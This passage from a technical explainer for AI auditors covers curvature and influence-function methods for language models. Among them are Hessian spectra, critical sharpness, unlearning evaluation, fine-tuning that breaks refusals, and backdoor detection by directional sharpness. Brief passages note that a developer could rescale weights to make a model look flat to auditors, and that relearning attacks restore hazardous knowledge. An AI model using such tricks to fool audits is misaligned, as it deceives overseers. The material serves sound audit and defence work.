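number of starting vectors × number of steps × two gradient passes.

Granziol and Juarev found that Hessian-vector products took nearly all of the method's running time, and the rest added less than 2%.

Memory can be a greater problem. Rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular, and the method then returns extra copies of eigenvalues it has already found, known as ghosts. The usual remedy is to subtract from each new vector its overlap with all the earlier ones, which requires storing them. For a model with 32 billion parameters, each vector takes 64 GB at two bytes per entry, and 100 of them take 6.4 TB, ten times the memory of a machine with eight 80 GB GPUs. Someone without that much memory can keep only the last few vectors, move the rest to disk, or take fewer steps.

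### Step size and rounding

Pearlmutter's exact method for Hessian-vector products often fails on large language models because fast attention code such as FlashAttention typically doesn't support second derivatives, as Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*. The auditor can switch to slower code or use the finite-difference method from section 1, which subtracts two nearby gradients.

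Granziol and Juarev chose finite differences, computing one gradient on each side of the trained parameters at a distance ε. Each GPU shifts only the slice of the model it already holds, so the method also works when the model is spread over many GPUs.

If the step ε is too long, it reaches places where the curvature is different, and the resulting error grows with ε². If it is too short, rounding error dominates, and this error grows with 1/ε. The best step is proportional to the cube root of the number format's precision. For 32-bit numbers, Granziol and Juarev put it at 0.001 to 0.01, with a typical error of about 0.00001. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, the best step is about 0.1 and the error is about 0.01, a thousand times the 32-bit error.

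In their experiments, shorter steps worked better than those the formula gives. On Pythia-160M, a few large eigenvalues stood apart from the rest at steps between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and 0.01, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. A bad step size therefore produces a plausible-looking plot without an error message. Anyone running such a probe should try several steps and trust only features that appear at more than one.

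The formula leaves out another rounding problem. A vector of length 1 with 160 million entries of similar size has entries of about 0.00008. A step of 0.00001 along it would move each weight by about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. But a 32-bit weight near 0.02 can change only in jumps of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so it would not move. This may be why the shortest step failed. The problem gets worse as the model grows, because the entries of a unit vector shrink.

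### Timings and a very large spectrum

Granziol and Juarev report 22.21 seconds per Hessian-vector product on Qwen 32B, an open-weight language model, using eight GPUs and a batch of 80 sequences. Computing a spectrum with 100 steps from each of 10 starting vectors needs 1,000 products, which would take about 6.2 hours on the eight GPUs, or about 49 GPU-hours.

The estimate of 49 GPU-hours covers a single batch. If the sequences are 1,024 tokens long, as in the paper's other runs on this model, the batch holds about 82,000 tokens, and a million tokens would take roughly 600 GPU-hours. The estimate is also uncertain by a factor of about two. Elsewhere the paper gives a time of 9.36 seconds for the same model on one eight-GPU node with a batch of 64, which would lower the estimate to 21 GPU-hours. The smaller batch accounts for only part of the difference.

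At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, 49 GPU-hours cost about $150, so money is not the main obstacle to measuring a spectrum on a small sample for a model of this size. The main obstacle may be making the code work with the model's training setup.

Granziol and Juarev also estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, which they believe is the first such estimate for a language model of that scale. They took 10 Lanczos steps on 64-token sequences of Wikipedia text and did not have enough memory to correct for overlap between the vectors. Ten steps from one starting vector yield at most ten estimated eigenvalues, while the matrix has 120 billion.

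The spectrum contained very large negative eigenvalues. Granziol and Juarev infer that the model has not memorised the text and suggest a possible connection to hallucination, though they call the plot only indicative because they do not know how OpenAI trained the model. A simpler explanation is that nobody trained this model to minimise its loss on short fragments of Wikipedia alone, so there is little reason to expect it to sit at a minimum of that loss. The rounding problem may also apply, because the run used a step of 0.0001, which would move a typical weight by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, again too little to change a 32-bit weight near 0.02. The result shows that the method is feasible at this scale, but an auditor could not base a safety finding on it.

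### Critical sharpness

Kalra and colleagues studied critical sharpness, a measure that takes far less compute. They take the direction in which training would next move the parameters and find the smallest learning rate (the multiplier on that move) at which the loss goes up. Critical sharpness is 2 divided by this learning rate, so it is high when even a short step raises the loss.

The search starts from a guessed learning rate and doubles or halves it until the critical value lies between two tested rates. It then repeatedly halves the interval. This requires no second derivatives and usually takes five or six forward passes, though the first search can take more if the guess is bad.

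Critical sharpness depends on the gradient's direction. Section 1's example had the loss 50a² + ½b², a valley with sharpness 100 everywhere. At a = 0.1, b = 1, the gradient points mostly up the steep wall, and the critical sharpness is 99. At a = 0, b = 1, the gradient points along the flat floor, and the critical sharpness is 1, even though the Hessian is the same. If the loss is close to quadratic, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by how strongly the gradient points along each eigenvector, so it can miss a steep direction altogether.

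| Measure | Gradient passes | GPU-hours for one batch on the 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Critical sharpness (one gradient, six forward passes) | About 3 | 0.07 |
| Trace from 100 probes | 200 | 4.9 |
| Largest eigenvalue (one starting vector, 100 steps) | 200 | 4.9 |
| Spectrum (10 starting vectors, 100 steps each) | 2,000 | 49 |

The GPU-hours use the slower of Granziol and Juarev's two timings and count a forward pass as a third of a gradient pass.

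Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness on checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. Critical sharpness fell quickly at the start of training and then rose for the rest of it. Researchers had seen the same rise in small networks, but not in a language model of this size.

A variant, relative critical sharpness, is based on how far a model's weights can move in the training direction for one data set before the loss on another starts to rise. Kalra and colleagues used it to choose how much general web text to mix into training on mathematics, and it suggested a share of about 0.7. When they trained models on different mixtures, a share of around 0.6 gave the best compromise between mathematics and general knowledge.

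An auditor could adapt this to estimate how far a customer can fine-tune a model before it starts to lose its refusals, by taking the direction from the customer's data and measuring the loss on refusals. Kalra and colleagues ran no safety test, so this use is untested. The auditor could instead fine-tune a copy on a hundred examples and count how often it still refuses, which also takes little compute.

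### One model, many sharpness values

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that one can change the parameters of a common kind of network so that it computes exactly the same function but sits at a much sharper minimum. This result is an old objection to reading anything into sharpness.

The two-parameter model from section 1, whose output is a × b, shows this. With a target of 1, its Hessian at a = b = 1 is [[1, 1], [1, 1]], and its sharpness is 2. Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 leaves the output at 1, but the Hessian becomes [[0.01, 1], [1, 100]] and the sharpness rises to 100.01.

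The same trick works on whole layers in networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones as they are. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) describes multiplying the weights of one layer by a positive number and dividing those of the next layer by the same number, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A developer who wanted a model to look flat could use the trick in reverse, and behavioural tests would not detect it.

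Researchers have proposed several corrections, and most of them work on the toy model.

- Adaptive sharpness allows larger changes to larger weights. In the example, this means multiplying each Hessian entry by the two weights it belongs to, which gives [[1, 1], [1, 1]] both before and after the rescaling. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) shows that this removes the main rescaling problems in common image networks, including vision transformers.
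- *Minimum sharpness* (2021) takes the smallest trace that any rescaling can produce. The trace here is a² + b², and with a × b fixed at 1 its minimum is 2.
- *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) uses the shape of the spectrum and ignores its overall size. Rescaling a layer multiplies all the eigenvalues of that layer's Hessian by the same factor, and normalising them removes it.
- Another approach uses the Fisher matrix, which is built from gradients of the model's log-probabilities. In theory this makes sharpness independent of how one writes down the parameters. But *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports that the version researchers can actually compute, which uses the data's own labels and only the diagonal, still shifts under rescaling, though much less than ordinary sharpness does.

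Language models have more ways to change their parameters without changing their behaviour. In a basic attention head, for example, one can multiply the query weights by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect in the key weights. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites work arguing that transformers therefore need a more elaborate correction than simple rescaling does.

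A difference in raw sharpness between two developers' models means very little. Comparing one model before and after a short fine-tuning run is safer, since the weights move little and nobody has deliberately rescaled them. An auditor can easily test a proposed measure by rescaling a copy of the model, confirming that its outputs are the same, and measuring again. If the number changes, the auditor should not use the measure to compare models.

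### Fault diagnosis in attention models

In *Can Hessian-Based Insights Support Fault Diagnosis in Attention-based Models?*, Jahan and Rahman (2025) tried to use the Hessian to find fragile parts of three small models: a document classifier, a video classifier and DistilBERT, a compact language model. They simulated faults by adding random noise to the attention weights during training, then compared the Hessian's trace and top eigenvalues across layers.

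The trace alone doesn't show whether a loss surface is concave or convex, or how stable it is. The document classifier has one attention layer for words and another for sentences. The word layer had a trace of −5.72, and Jahan and Rahman call its loss surface concave and highly unstable. The sentence layer had a trace of 2.86, and they call its surface convex and stable. But a concave surface has no positive eigenvalues, and those listed for the word layer include 0.4493 as well as −0.4186, so its surface curves up in some directions and down in others. The sentence layer also has a slightly negative eigenvalue, which a convex surface would not have.

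They also looked at the Hessian's off-diagonal entries, which show how changing one parameter affects the slope in another. One entry linking the two layers was −0.68. When they perturbed the word-level parameters, the share of inconsistent predictions rose from 5% to 30%. Lowering the learning rate for those parameters reduced the share to 10% and moved the entry to −0.41. This is a sensible repair, and the Hessian may have helped them find it.

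Jahan and Rahman conclude that the Hessian locates faults better than gradients alone. They also plotted the loss as they added noise to each layer, and it varied most in the layers with negative Hessian traces. An engineer could have found the same layers with this noise test, which needs only forward passes and neither gradients nor the Hessian.

### Did unlearning work?

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. An auditor can test whether the model still gives the answers by asking it questions, but a model that no longer answers may still contain the knowledge.

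*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measures what unlearning does inside the model. The method uses three kinds of text: the material to forget, related material the model should keep, and general text. For each, it computes two scores by comparing the model before and after unlearning. CoFi compares squared gradients parameter by parameter, and CHess compares the diagonal of the Hessian, estimated with four Hutchinson probes and finite differences. Good unlearning should change the scores much more on the material to forget than on the related material.

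One study tested 12 unlearning methods on four language models. On Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity, three methods barely changed the model, one had an effect somewhat concentrated on the target, four affected related material at least as much as the target, and four damaged the model generally.

This classification depends only on CoFi, not on the curvature score, CHess. CHess also has a high floor. For the three methods that barely changed the model, CoFi was below 1%, but CHess was between 22% and 29%. More probes do not remove the floor. In a separate sensitivity test on the biology text, CHess for one of these methods was 7.4% with two probes, 11.1% with four and 11.3% with eight. The main results give 20.7% for the same method and text. Without a near-unchanged model for comparison, an auditor could easily take a 25% change in curvature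 as a sign that unlearning had an effect. When a method really changes the model, CHess rises well above its floor, to around 50% or more on the material to forget.

Ataee and Triantafillou compared their CoFi scores with two direct tests. One measured how much accuracy the model lost on the hazardous questions and on related harmless ones. If CoFi reflected this loss, methods with a larger gap in CoFi between the two kinds of text should also have had a larger gap in lost accuracy. Across the 12 methods, the two gaps were essentially uncorrelated (−0.13). One method, based on direct preference optimisation, changed CoFi by 17.8% on related material and 7.6% on the target, yet accuracy on related questions fell by only 6.6%. Either the change in CoFi reflected damage that the questions did not detect, or it reflected a change with no practical effect. Ataee and Triantafillou say they cannot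 tell which from their results.

The other test was a relearning attack, which briefly trains the model on some of the forgotten material to see whether the knowledge returns. For two methods, accuracy rose by 27 and 30 percentage points, so those models had not really lost the knowledge. Across the 11 models attacked, those with a larger CoFi change on the target tended to recover more (rank correlation 0.65). Part of this correlation is almost automatic, because a model that forgot nothing has nothing to recover. Among the methods that changed the model without wrecking it, the one with the most recovery had also lost the most accuracy on hazardous questions, so plain test scores might have predicted recovery about as well. CHess showed a similar pattern, but Ataee and Triantafillou do not claim that it predicts recovery.

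A full TRIAGE evaluation took two to three hours on three GPUs for the smaller models. For a 32-billion-parameter model it took nine to ten hours, even with CHess cut to one probe and 50 texts per sample. The unlearning took 10 to 15 minutes. For each smaller model, CHess alone needs about 24,000 single-example gradients: three samples of 200 texts from each of five collections, with four probes and two gradients per probe. The relearning attack needs 250, because it trains on 50 documents five times. An auditor who wants to know whether dangerous knowledge can come back should run the attack first. CoFi could then help explain a surprising result, and there seems to be little reason to run CHess as well.

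### Curvature and broken refusals

Fine-tuning a chatbot on harmless data can make it stop refusing harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the curvature. The models they tested refused almost every harmful request at first. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, the models gave unsafe answers to up to 85.7% of harmful requests.

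The largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix on refusals was measured for each part of the network. In one module of the last layer, it grew by a factor of 11.2. On science questions, it grew by a factor of only 1.2, and the models lost only about 10% of their accuracy. Copying internal activations between the models from before and after fine-tuning showed that the final layer had the most control over whether the model refused.

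This is useful for repairing the model, but it would not have been a good warning. Before the harmless fine-tuning, safety training had made most layers about 100 times flatter on refusals than in the original model. An auditor who took flatness as a sign of robustness would have passed the model, and fine-tuning on 100 examples then broke it. The low curvature may partly reflect that the model already refused reliably, because the gradient on a refusal is small when the model gives that refusal a high probability. But this can't fully explain the change after fine-tuning, since the middle layers became flatter while the last ones became sharper.

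In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) plotted the loss of Llama-3 8B along two directions, before and after fine-tuning, and compared the curvature of the two surfaces. The surfaces differed by only 1.46% on harmful content, compared with 20.37% on general data. This seems to contradict the result from Guo and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. Guo and colleagues used refusals and looked for the steepest direction in each part of the network, while Bach and colleagues used harmful content and a grid of points in just two directions. An auditor who had only the 1.46% figure might conclude that fine-tuning had not affected safety, even though fine-tuning of this kind often weakens it.

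Bach and colleagues use curvature to repair models. Their method raises the loss on harmful content and uses an approximate inverse Hessian to limit the damage to performance on ordinary tasks. On Llama-3.1 8B, it reduced the rate of harmful responses to 3.0%, compared with 8.1% for the best other method they tested. They measured this by sending the models harmful prompts and judging the answers, which is also how an auditor would discover the problem.

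### Looking for a case where curvature wins

None of the studies above shows a landscape measure detecting unsafe behaviour better than a direct test for that behaviour. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) probably comes closest. It aims for a measure that outsiders could use to judge whether a model works well on new data, even if something had gone wrong in training. Ordinary sharpness covers only the area around a single point, so it can miss a narrow flat spot next to a steep slope. It can also miss steep slopes that affect only some training examples and disappear in the average.

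Tan and colleagues move the parameters through a short series of small steps, each chosen to raise the loss on a small random batch of training data, and record the sharpness after each one. If the model sits in a narrow flat region, the steps soon reach sharper parts of the loss surface, but if the region is broad, they stay within it. They call this measure directional sharpness, a name that Kalra and colleagues use for a different quantity. They report that it flags overfitted and backdoored models that both test accuracy and ordinary sharpness miss, and that it takes a quarter of the time that computing test accuracy takes.

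That is an advantage over test accuracy, but test accuracy is a weak baseline for detecting backdoors, because a normal test set does not contain the trigger. A fairer comparison would be with a method that searches for triggers or suspicious training examples. The auditor also needs the training data to compute the measure, and could inspect that data directly. Directional sharpness seems most useful as a quick first check on many small models, to decide which to examine more closely.

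There is also evidence that curvature over the parameters is a poor way to detect backdoors. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) reports that poisoning a simple classifier of handwritten digits barely changed the largest eigenvalue of its parameter Hessian but changed the input Hessian much more. The paper also cites earlier work in which attackers edited the parameters directly and avoided the sharp curvature that some researchers associate with backdoors.

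## Approximating the inverse Hessian with K-FAC and EK-FAC

Estimating a trace or a spectrum requires only Hessian-vector products, but an influence score requires multiplying the inverse Hessian by the query gradient. K-FAC and EK-FAC replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix that is easy to invert. Iterative solvers keep a more accurate matrix and use many Hessian-vector products to approximate the result. K-FAC and EK-FAC need much less compute per query, but extra compute cannot remove the errors from their simpler matrix.

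### From the Hessian to one block per layer

The first simplification replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix from section 1. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) note in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* that the omitted part is zero when the model fits its data perfectly or when its outputs are linear in the parameters. Hong and colleagues add that in a network with ReLU activations, the omitted part contains only interactions between layers, so the Gauss-Newton matrix has the correct curvature within each layer.

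The next simplification drops every remaining interaction between layers. This leaves one block for each weight matrix, and inverting the blocks separately takes far less computation than inverting the whole.

Suppose the two parameters of section 1's model, whose output is a × b, belong to different layers. At a = b = 1, the Gauss-Newton matrix is [[1, 1], [1, 1]], and keeping only each layer's block gives [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. Raising a slightly and lowering b by the same amount hardly changes a × b, so the true Gauss-Newton curvature in that direction is zero, but the block version has a curvature of 1. With damping of 0.01, the true inverse multiplies any part of a gradient in that direction by 100, while the block version's inverse multiplies it by about 1.

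Some theory supports dropping these interactions. In networks with one hidden layer at the start of training, they become relatively small as the number of output classes grows. A language model has tens of thousands of classes, one for each token. But language models are deep, and Hong and colleagues found that interactions between layers grew strongly with depth in their networks.

### Two small matrices for each layer

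A single block is still too large to store. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its block has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, which take up more than a petabyte at four bytes each.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses the structure of the gradient to shrink the block. For a single example, the gradient on the weight from input j to output i is aⱼgᵢ, where aⱼ is the value of input j and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to output i. For the cross-entropy loss, each entry of the Gauss-Newton block is the average of a product of two such gradients, aⱼgᵢ × aₗgₖ. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that these gradients must use labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Using the labels in the data gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher,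 which lacks some of the Gauss-Newton matrix's properties.

K-FAC replaces the average of the product with a product of averages:

average of (aⱼaₗ × gᵢgₖ) ≈ (average of aⱼaₗ) × (average of gᵢgₖ).

The averages on the right fill two matrices, A for the inputs and S for the output gradients. For the 4,096 × 4,096 layer, A and S together have about 34 million entries. K-FAC approximates the block as their Kronecker product, a large matrix made of copies of S, each multiplied by one entry of A. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the two inverses, so K-FAC can invert A and S separately without building the large matrix.

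K-FAC's approximation is exact only if the inputs and the output gradients are unrelated. Suppose a layer has a single weight and we have two examples, with (input, output gradient) pairs (2, 2) and (0, 0). The gradients on the weight are 4 and 0, so the true curvature, the average of their squares, is (16 + 0) / 2 = 8. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input, 2, by the average squared output gradient, also 2, and gets 4, which is half the true curvature and therefore doubles the influence score.

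K-FAC can also overestimate the curvature, and this error can be much larger. If the pairs are (2, 0) and (0, 2), both gradients on the weight are zero, so the true curvature is also zero, but K-FAC still gives 4. With damping of 0.01, the correct inverse is 100 and K-FAC's is about 0.25.

### Correcting the eigenvalues

EK-FAC, or eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, fixes both of these examples. It works as follows.

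1. Run the model on a sample of training data, draw labels from its predictions, and compute A and S for each layer.
2. Find the eigenvectors of A and S. Together they define a new set of axes for the layer's weights.
3. Run the sample again, express each gradient along the new axes, and average the squares. These averages are the EK-FAC eigenvalues.
4. For each query, express the query gradient along the same axes, divide each coordinate by its eigenvalue plus the damping, and convert the result back.

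Step 3 averages the squared gradients directly, so it gives 8 in the first example and 0 in the second. The auditor does the first three steps once per model. Together they take about two gradient passes over the sample, plus the time to find the eigenvectors. Step 4 takes four matrix multiplications per layer.

The corrected eigenvalues add about 17 million numbers for the 4,096 × 4,096 layer, bringing the total to about 50 million, three times the number of weights in the layer. The ratio is higher for the rectangular layers in a transformer's MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, give a ratio of 5.25 when one side of the layer is four times as long as the other. They compute these matrices in advance and store them on disk.

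EK-FAC cannot correct wrong eigenvectors, because it keeps the axes from step 2. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the inputs and output gradients are both (2, 1) on the first example and both (2, −1) on the second. The weight from input 2 to output 1 has gradients of 2 and −2, and so does the weight from input 1 to output 2. Since these two weights always have the same gradient, their true curvature matrix is [[4, 4], [4, 4]], with curvature 8 when they move together and 0 when they move in opposite directions. But A and S are both diag(4, 1), so EK-FAC's axes are the individual weights. It assigns each weight a curvature of 4 and leaves out their correlation, so its estimate is 4 in both directions, and more data of the same kind would not change that.

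### Matrix errors and attribution errors

Hong and colleagues measured how much each simplification degrades the scores in practice. They used networks small enough to invert the full Hessian, and tested the scores directly against the 5,000 retrainings per setting described in section 1. In general, LDS was highest for the Hessian and slightly lower for the Gauss-Newton matrix, followed by the layer blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC, in that order.

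They also measured each matrix's error by multiplying training gradients by the approximate inverse, then by the true Hessian, and checking how far the results were from the original gradients. The table shows how much each step contributed to the total matrix error and to the total drop in LDS between the Hessian and K-FAC. The networks had eight layers of 16 units.

| Step | Share of error, 10 epochs | Share of LDS drop, 10 epochs | Share of error, 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS drop, 1,000 epochs |
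|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton matrix | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| Gauss-Newton matrix to layer blocks | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% (a small gain) | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

The size of the matrix error does not predict the loss in attribution quality. After 10 epochs of training, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused only 3.5% of the error but almost three quarters of the drop in LDS. In four-layer networks trained for 100 epochs, the same step caused 0.17% of the error and 40% of the drop.

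The error measure may be part of the reason. If an approximation puts the curvature along an eigenvector ten times too low, applying its inverse makes a gradient in that direction ten times too long, and the relative squared error is 81. If the curvature is ten times too high, the relative squared error is 0.81. Yet the direction's contribution to the influence score is wrong by a factor of ten in both cases. The measure therefore understates errors that make a nearly flat direction look steep.

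In their abstract, Hong and colleagues attribute most of the matrix error and most of the loss in influence quality to K-FAC's eigenvalues. Their tables support this for the matrix error in most settings, but the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC never accounts for more than 46% of the drop in LDS. Correcting the eigenvalues is still worthwhile because it needs only one more pass over the sample.

It is hard to know which column applies to a large language model. A model that saw most of its data once may resemble the network trained for 10 epochs more than the one trained for 1,000. But large models are also much wider, which should make the Gauss-Newton matrix more accurate, and Hong and colleagues tested no transformers. Instead of damping, which would have blurred the differences between methods, they discarded eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001, and they did not test other thresholds. The Gauss-Newton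 step matters most here because EK-FAC and the solvers described below all start from that matrix. If the early loss of accuracy from this step carries over to large models, a better approximation of the Gauss-Newton matrix will not recover it.

### A test of the block-diagonal assumption

Granziol and Juarev tested whether interactions between layers are small enough to ignore. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector and looked at the part of the result that belongs to one layer. Then they set the vector to zero outside that layer, multiplied again, and compared the two results. If layers did not interact, the results would be identical, with a relative error of 0 and a cosine similarity of 1.

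On Qwen-0.6B, a small language model with 28 layers, the average relative error was 0.94 and the average cosine was 0.31. On a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, the averages were 1.21 and 0.004. Granziol and Juarev conclude that block-diagonal approximations, including those used for influence functions, can fail catastrophically.

A simple check, which they do not report, supports the first result but not the second. The full product for a layer is the sum of a within-layer part and a cross-layer part. Reversing the sign of the random vector everywhere outside the layer reverses the cross-layer part and leaves the within-layer part unchanged. Both signs are equally likely, so the two parts should be perpendicular on average. If they are, the cosine equals the length of the within-layer product divided by the length of the full product, and the squared cosine and squared relative error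 add up to 1.

For Qwen-0.6B, the squares of the two averages add up to 0.98, or 1.00 after accounting for the reported spread between layers. For the coding model, the sum is about 1.5. Its relative error implies that the within-layer product was about 0.7 times as long as the full one, so the cosine should also have been about 0.7 instead of 0.004.

Noise is a likely explanation for the near-zero cosine, because two products that consist mostly of unrelated noise have a cosine near zero whatever the Hessian looks like. Granziol and Juarev left the coding model in training mode, which can switch off random parts of a network on each run, and their setup allowed low-precision arithmetic. Their finite-difference method magnifies any resulting noise. The products for the coding model were also more than 20 times smaller than those for Qwen-0.6B, so the same amount of noise would distort them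 more. Anyone repeating the test should compute one product twice with the same vector and data. If the two results disagree, the comparison between layers is uninformative.

The Qwen-0.6B result looks sound, but it does not show that EK-FAC's influence scores are wrong. A random vector is spread over all 28 layers, so even weak interactions between them add up. The within-layer part contributed about 11% of the squared length of the product, and each of the other 27 layers contributed about 3% on average. A real query gradient, which is not random, may be concentrated in a few layers.

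The test also used the full Hessian, while EK-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has fewer interactions between layers if the activations are ReLU or similar. But the test was lenient in treating a whole transformer layer as one block, since EK-FAC gives each weight matrix its own. Most importantly, the test never computed an inverse. Inverting can magnify interactions that are barely visible in a direct product, and damping can hide ones that are obvious there. A more relevant test would compute inverse products for real query gradients, both with EK-FAC and with a solver that makes no block assumption, and compare the resulting rankings.

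### Iterative solvers

Koh and Liang used a solver called LiSSA for their original influence functions. It looks for the vector x that gives the query gradient v when multiplied by the damped curvature matrix. At each step, it multiplies the current guess by the matrix, measures how far the result is from v, and corrects the guess:

new x = x + α × (v − (G + λI)x).

Here G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, estimated from a new small batch of data at each step, λ is the damping, and α is the step size. α must be below 1/(σ + λ), where σ is the largest eigenvalue of G, or the guesses may grow without limit.

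Section 1's valley, with curvature diag(100, 1), shows why the method is slow. The query gradient was (1, 1), so without damping the correct answer is (0.01, 1). If the method starts from zero with a step size of 0.01, the first coordinate reaches its correct value in one step, but the second is 0.01 after one step, 0.63 after 100 and 0.99 after 500. The steep direction limits the step size, so progress along the flat direction is slow.

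Stopping early changes the ranking. After one step, x is the query gradient multiplied by 0.01, so the scores are rescaled gradient similarity, and training example A scores 0.1 while B scores 0.01. B should score ten times as high as A, but it moves ahead only at step 11. Wang and colleagues show that stopping after J steps acts roughly like extra damping of 1/(αJ). An auditor who runs too few steps therefore spends compute on curvature but gets scores close to gradient similarity.

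*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) states that LiSSA often needs thousands of steps. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) shows how to choose LiSSA's settings from the matrix's largest eigenvalue and trace, which the methods in section 3 can estimate. It recommends a number of steps equal to about twice the largest eigenvalue divided by the damping.

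For Mistral 7B, with an estimated largest curvature eigenvalue of about 5,600, damping of 5 gives roughly 2,000 LiSSA steps. LiSSA may not converge if the batch is too small, even with a suitable step size, but 200 tokens are enough for this model. Each matrix-vector product takes three forward runs and one backward run, equivalent to about 1.7 gradient passes over the batch. The full solve therefore takes about as much compute as a gradient pass over 670,000 tokens, which is very little compared with scoring a large corpus. If the damping falls to 0.01, however, the same rule gives more than a million steps per query.

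Conjugate gradients is an older solver that chooses each new direction so as not to undo earlier progress. In exact arithmetic, it would solve the two-parameter valley in two steps. It relies on multiplying by the same matrix every time, so it works poorly when each step uses a different batch of data. An auditor can use one full, fixed sample at every step, but each step then takes more compute.

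Bao and colleagues compared these methods on a small transformer trained on newspaper text, with about 1.6 million parameters included in the analysis. They scored 500 training examples for each of ten queries and used the conjugate-gradient ranking as the reference.

| Method | Rank correlation with conjugate gradients | One-time preparation | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | Reference | None | 15 minutes |
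| LiSSA | 0.52 | None | 75 minutes |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 70 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
| Gradient similarity | 0.22 | None | 5.8 seconds |

EK-FAC takes less total time than conjugate gradients for five or more queries. It was also slightly faster per query than gradient similarity, but it should not be, so the difference probably comes from the code. Leaving out the attention layers, which held a quarter of the parameters, lowered EK-FAC's correlation to 0.52.

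The correlations measure agreement with a solver, and Bao and colleagues did no retraining in this comparison. The 0.22 for gradient similarity shows that it ranks examples differently from an influence function, as expected, but not which ranking better predicts the model's behaviour. The 0.61 for EK-FAC is more informative because EK-FAC and conjugate gradients are meant to compute the same scores. Even on a very small transformer, EK-FAC's simplifications changed the ranking considerably.

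### Using EK-FAC to speed up a solver

Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches in ASTRA. It takes the same steps as LiSSA but multiplies each correction by the EK-FAC inverse, which shortens the correction in steep directions and lengthens it in flat ones. In the valley example, a perfect EK-FAC inverse would give the right answer in one step. In a real network, ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC answer, and later steps reduce the errors left by EK-FAC's simplifications.

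ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps in tests against LiSSA-style iterations on small image and regression networks. It was also tested on GPT-2, an early language model, fine-tuned on 4,656 passages of text, with 1,000 copies retrained to measure LDS. In that test, ASTRA ran for 300 steps with 16 passages in each, or about two gradient passes over the fine-tuning set for every query.

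ASTRA improved on EK-FAC's LDS in almost all settings. It reached about 0.5 with one model in many of them, and averaging scores across models trained from different random seeds often raised this to 0.6. An auditor normally has only one model, so the single-model figure is the relevant one. The largest gain was on an image network with convolutional layers, where the LDS of the averaged scores rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA. A gain of that size is unlikely in a language-model audit, because EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for convolutional layers and standard language models have none.

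These results support the idea that errors in the inverse matter, since ASTRA and EK-FAC used the same gradients and damping. They also show that the errors matter most in directions of low curvature. LDS fell when Wang and colleagues kept only the high-curvature directions, and it continued to improve as the solver refined the low-curvature ones, even after the high-curvature ones had converged.

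For a large audit, it seems sensible to run EK-FAC on every query and ASTRA on the few that will influence a decision. If the two methods give nearly the same top-ranked documents, the auditor can be more confident that EK-FAC's simplifications did not determine which documents ranked highest. The methods could still share errors from the Gauss-Newton matrix and from the assumptions behind influence functions.

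### Choosing the damping

Section 1 showed that the damping can determine how examples rank. Directions with curvature far above λ keep their full correction, while those with curvature far below λ are all scaled by nearly the same factor, 1/λ.

A damping value is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the eigenvalues. Klochkov and Liu used 5 for their recommended settings, Wang and colleagues used values from about 0.0009 to 0.1, and Bao and colleagues tried values from 0.00000001 to 0.0001. For Mistral 7B, Klochkov and Liu's figures give an average eigenvalue of about 0.00008, so their damping is about 60,000 times the average. The eigenvalues are all nonnegative and sum to roughly 570,000, so at most about 115,000 of the seven billion directions can have curvature above 5. LiSSA needs a manageable amount of compute at that setting largely because the damping removes most of the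 curvature's effect.

With EK-FAC, a small damping value takes no more compute than a large one, because the auditor applies the damping only when dividing by the eigenvalues.

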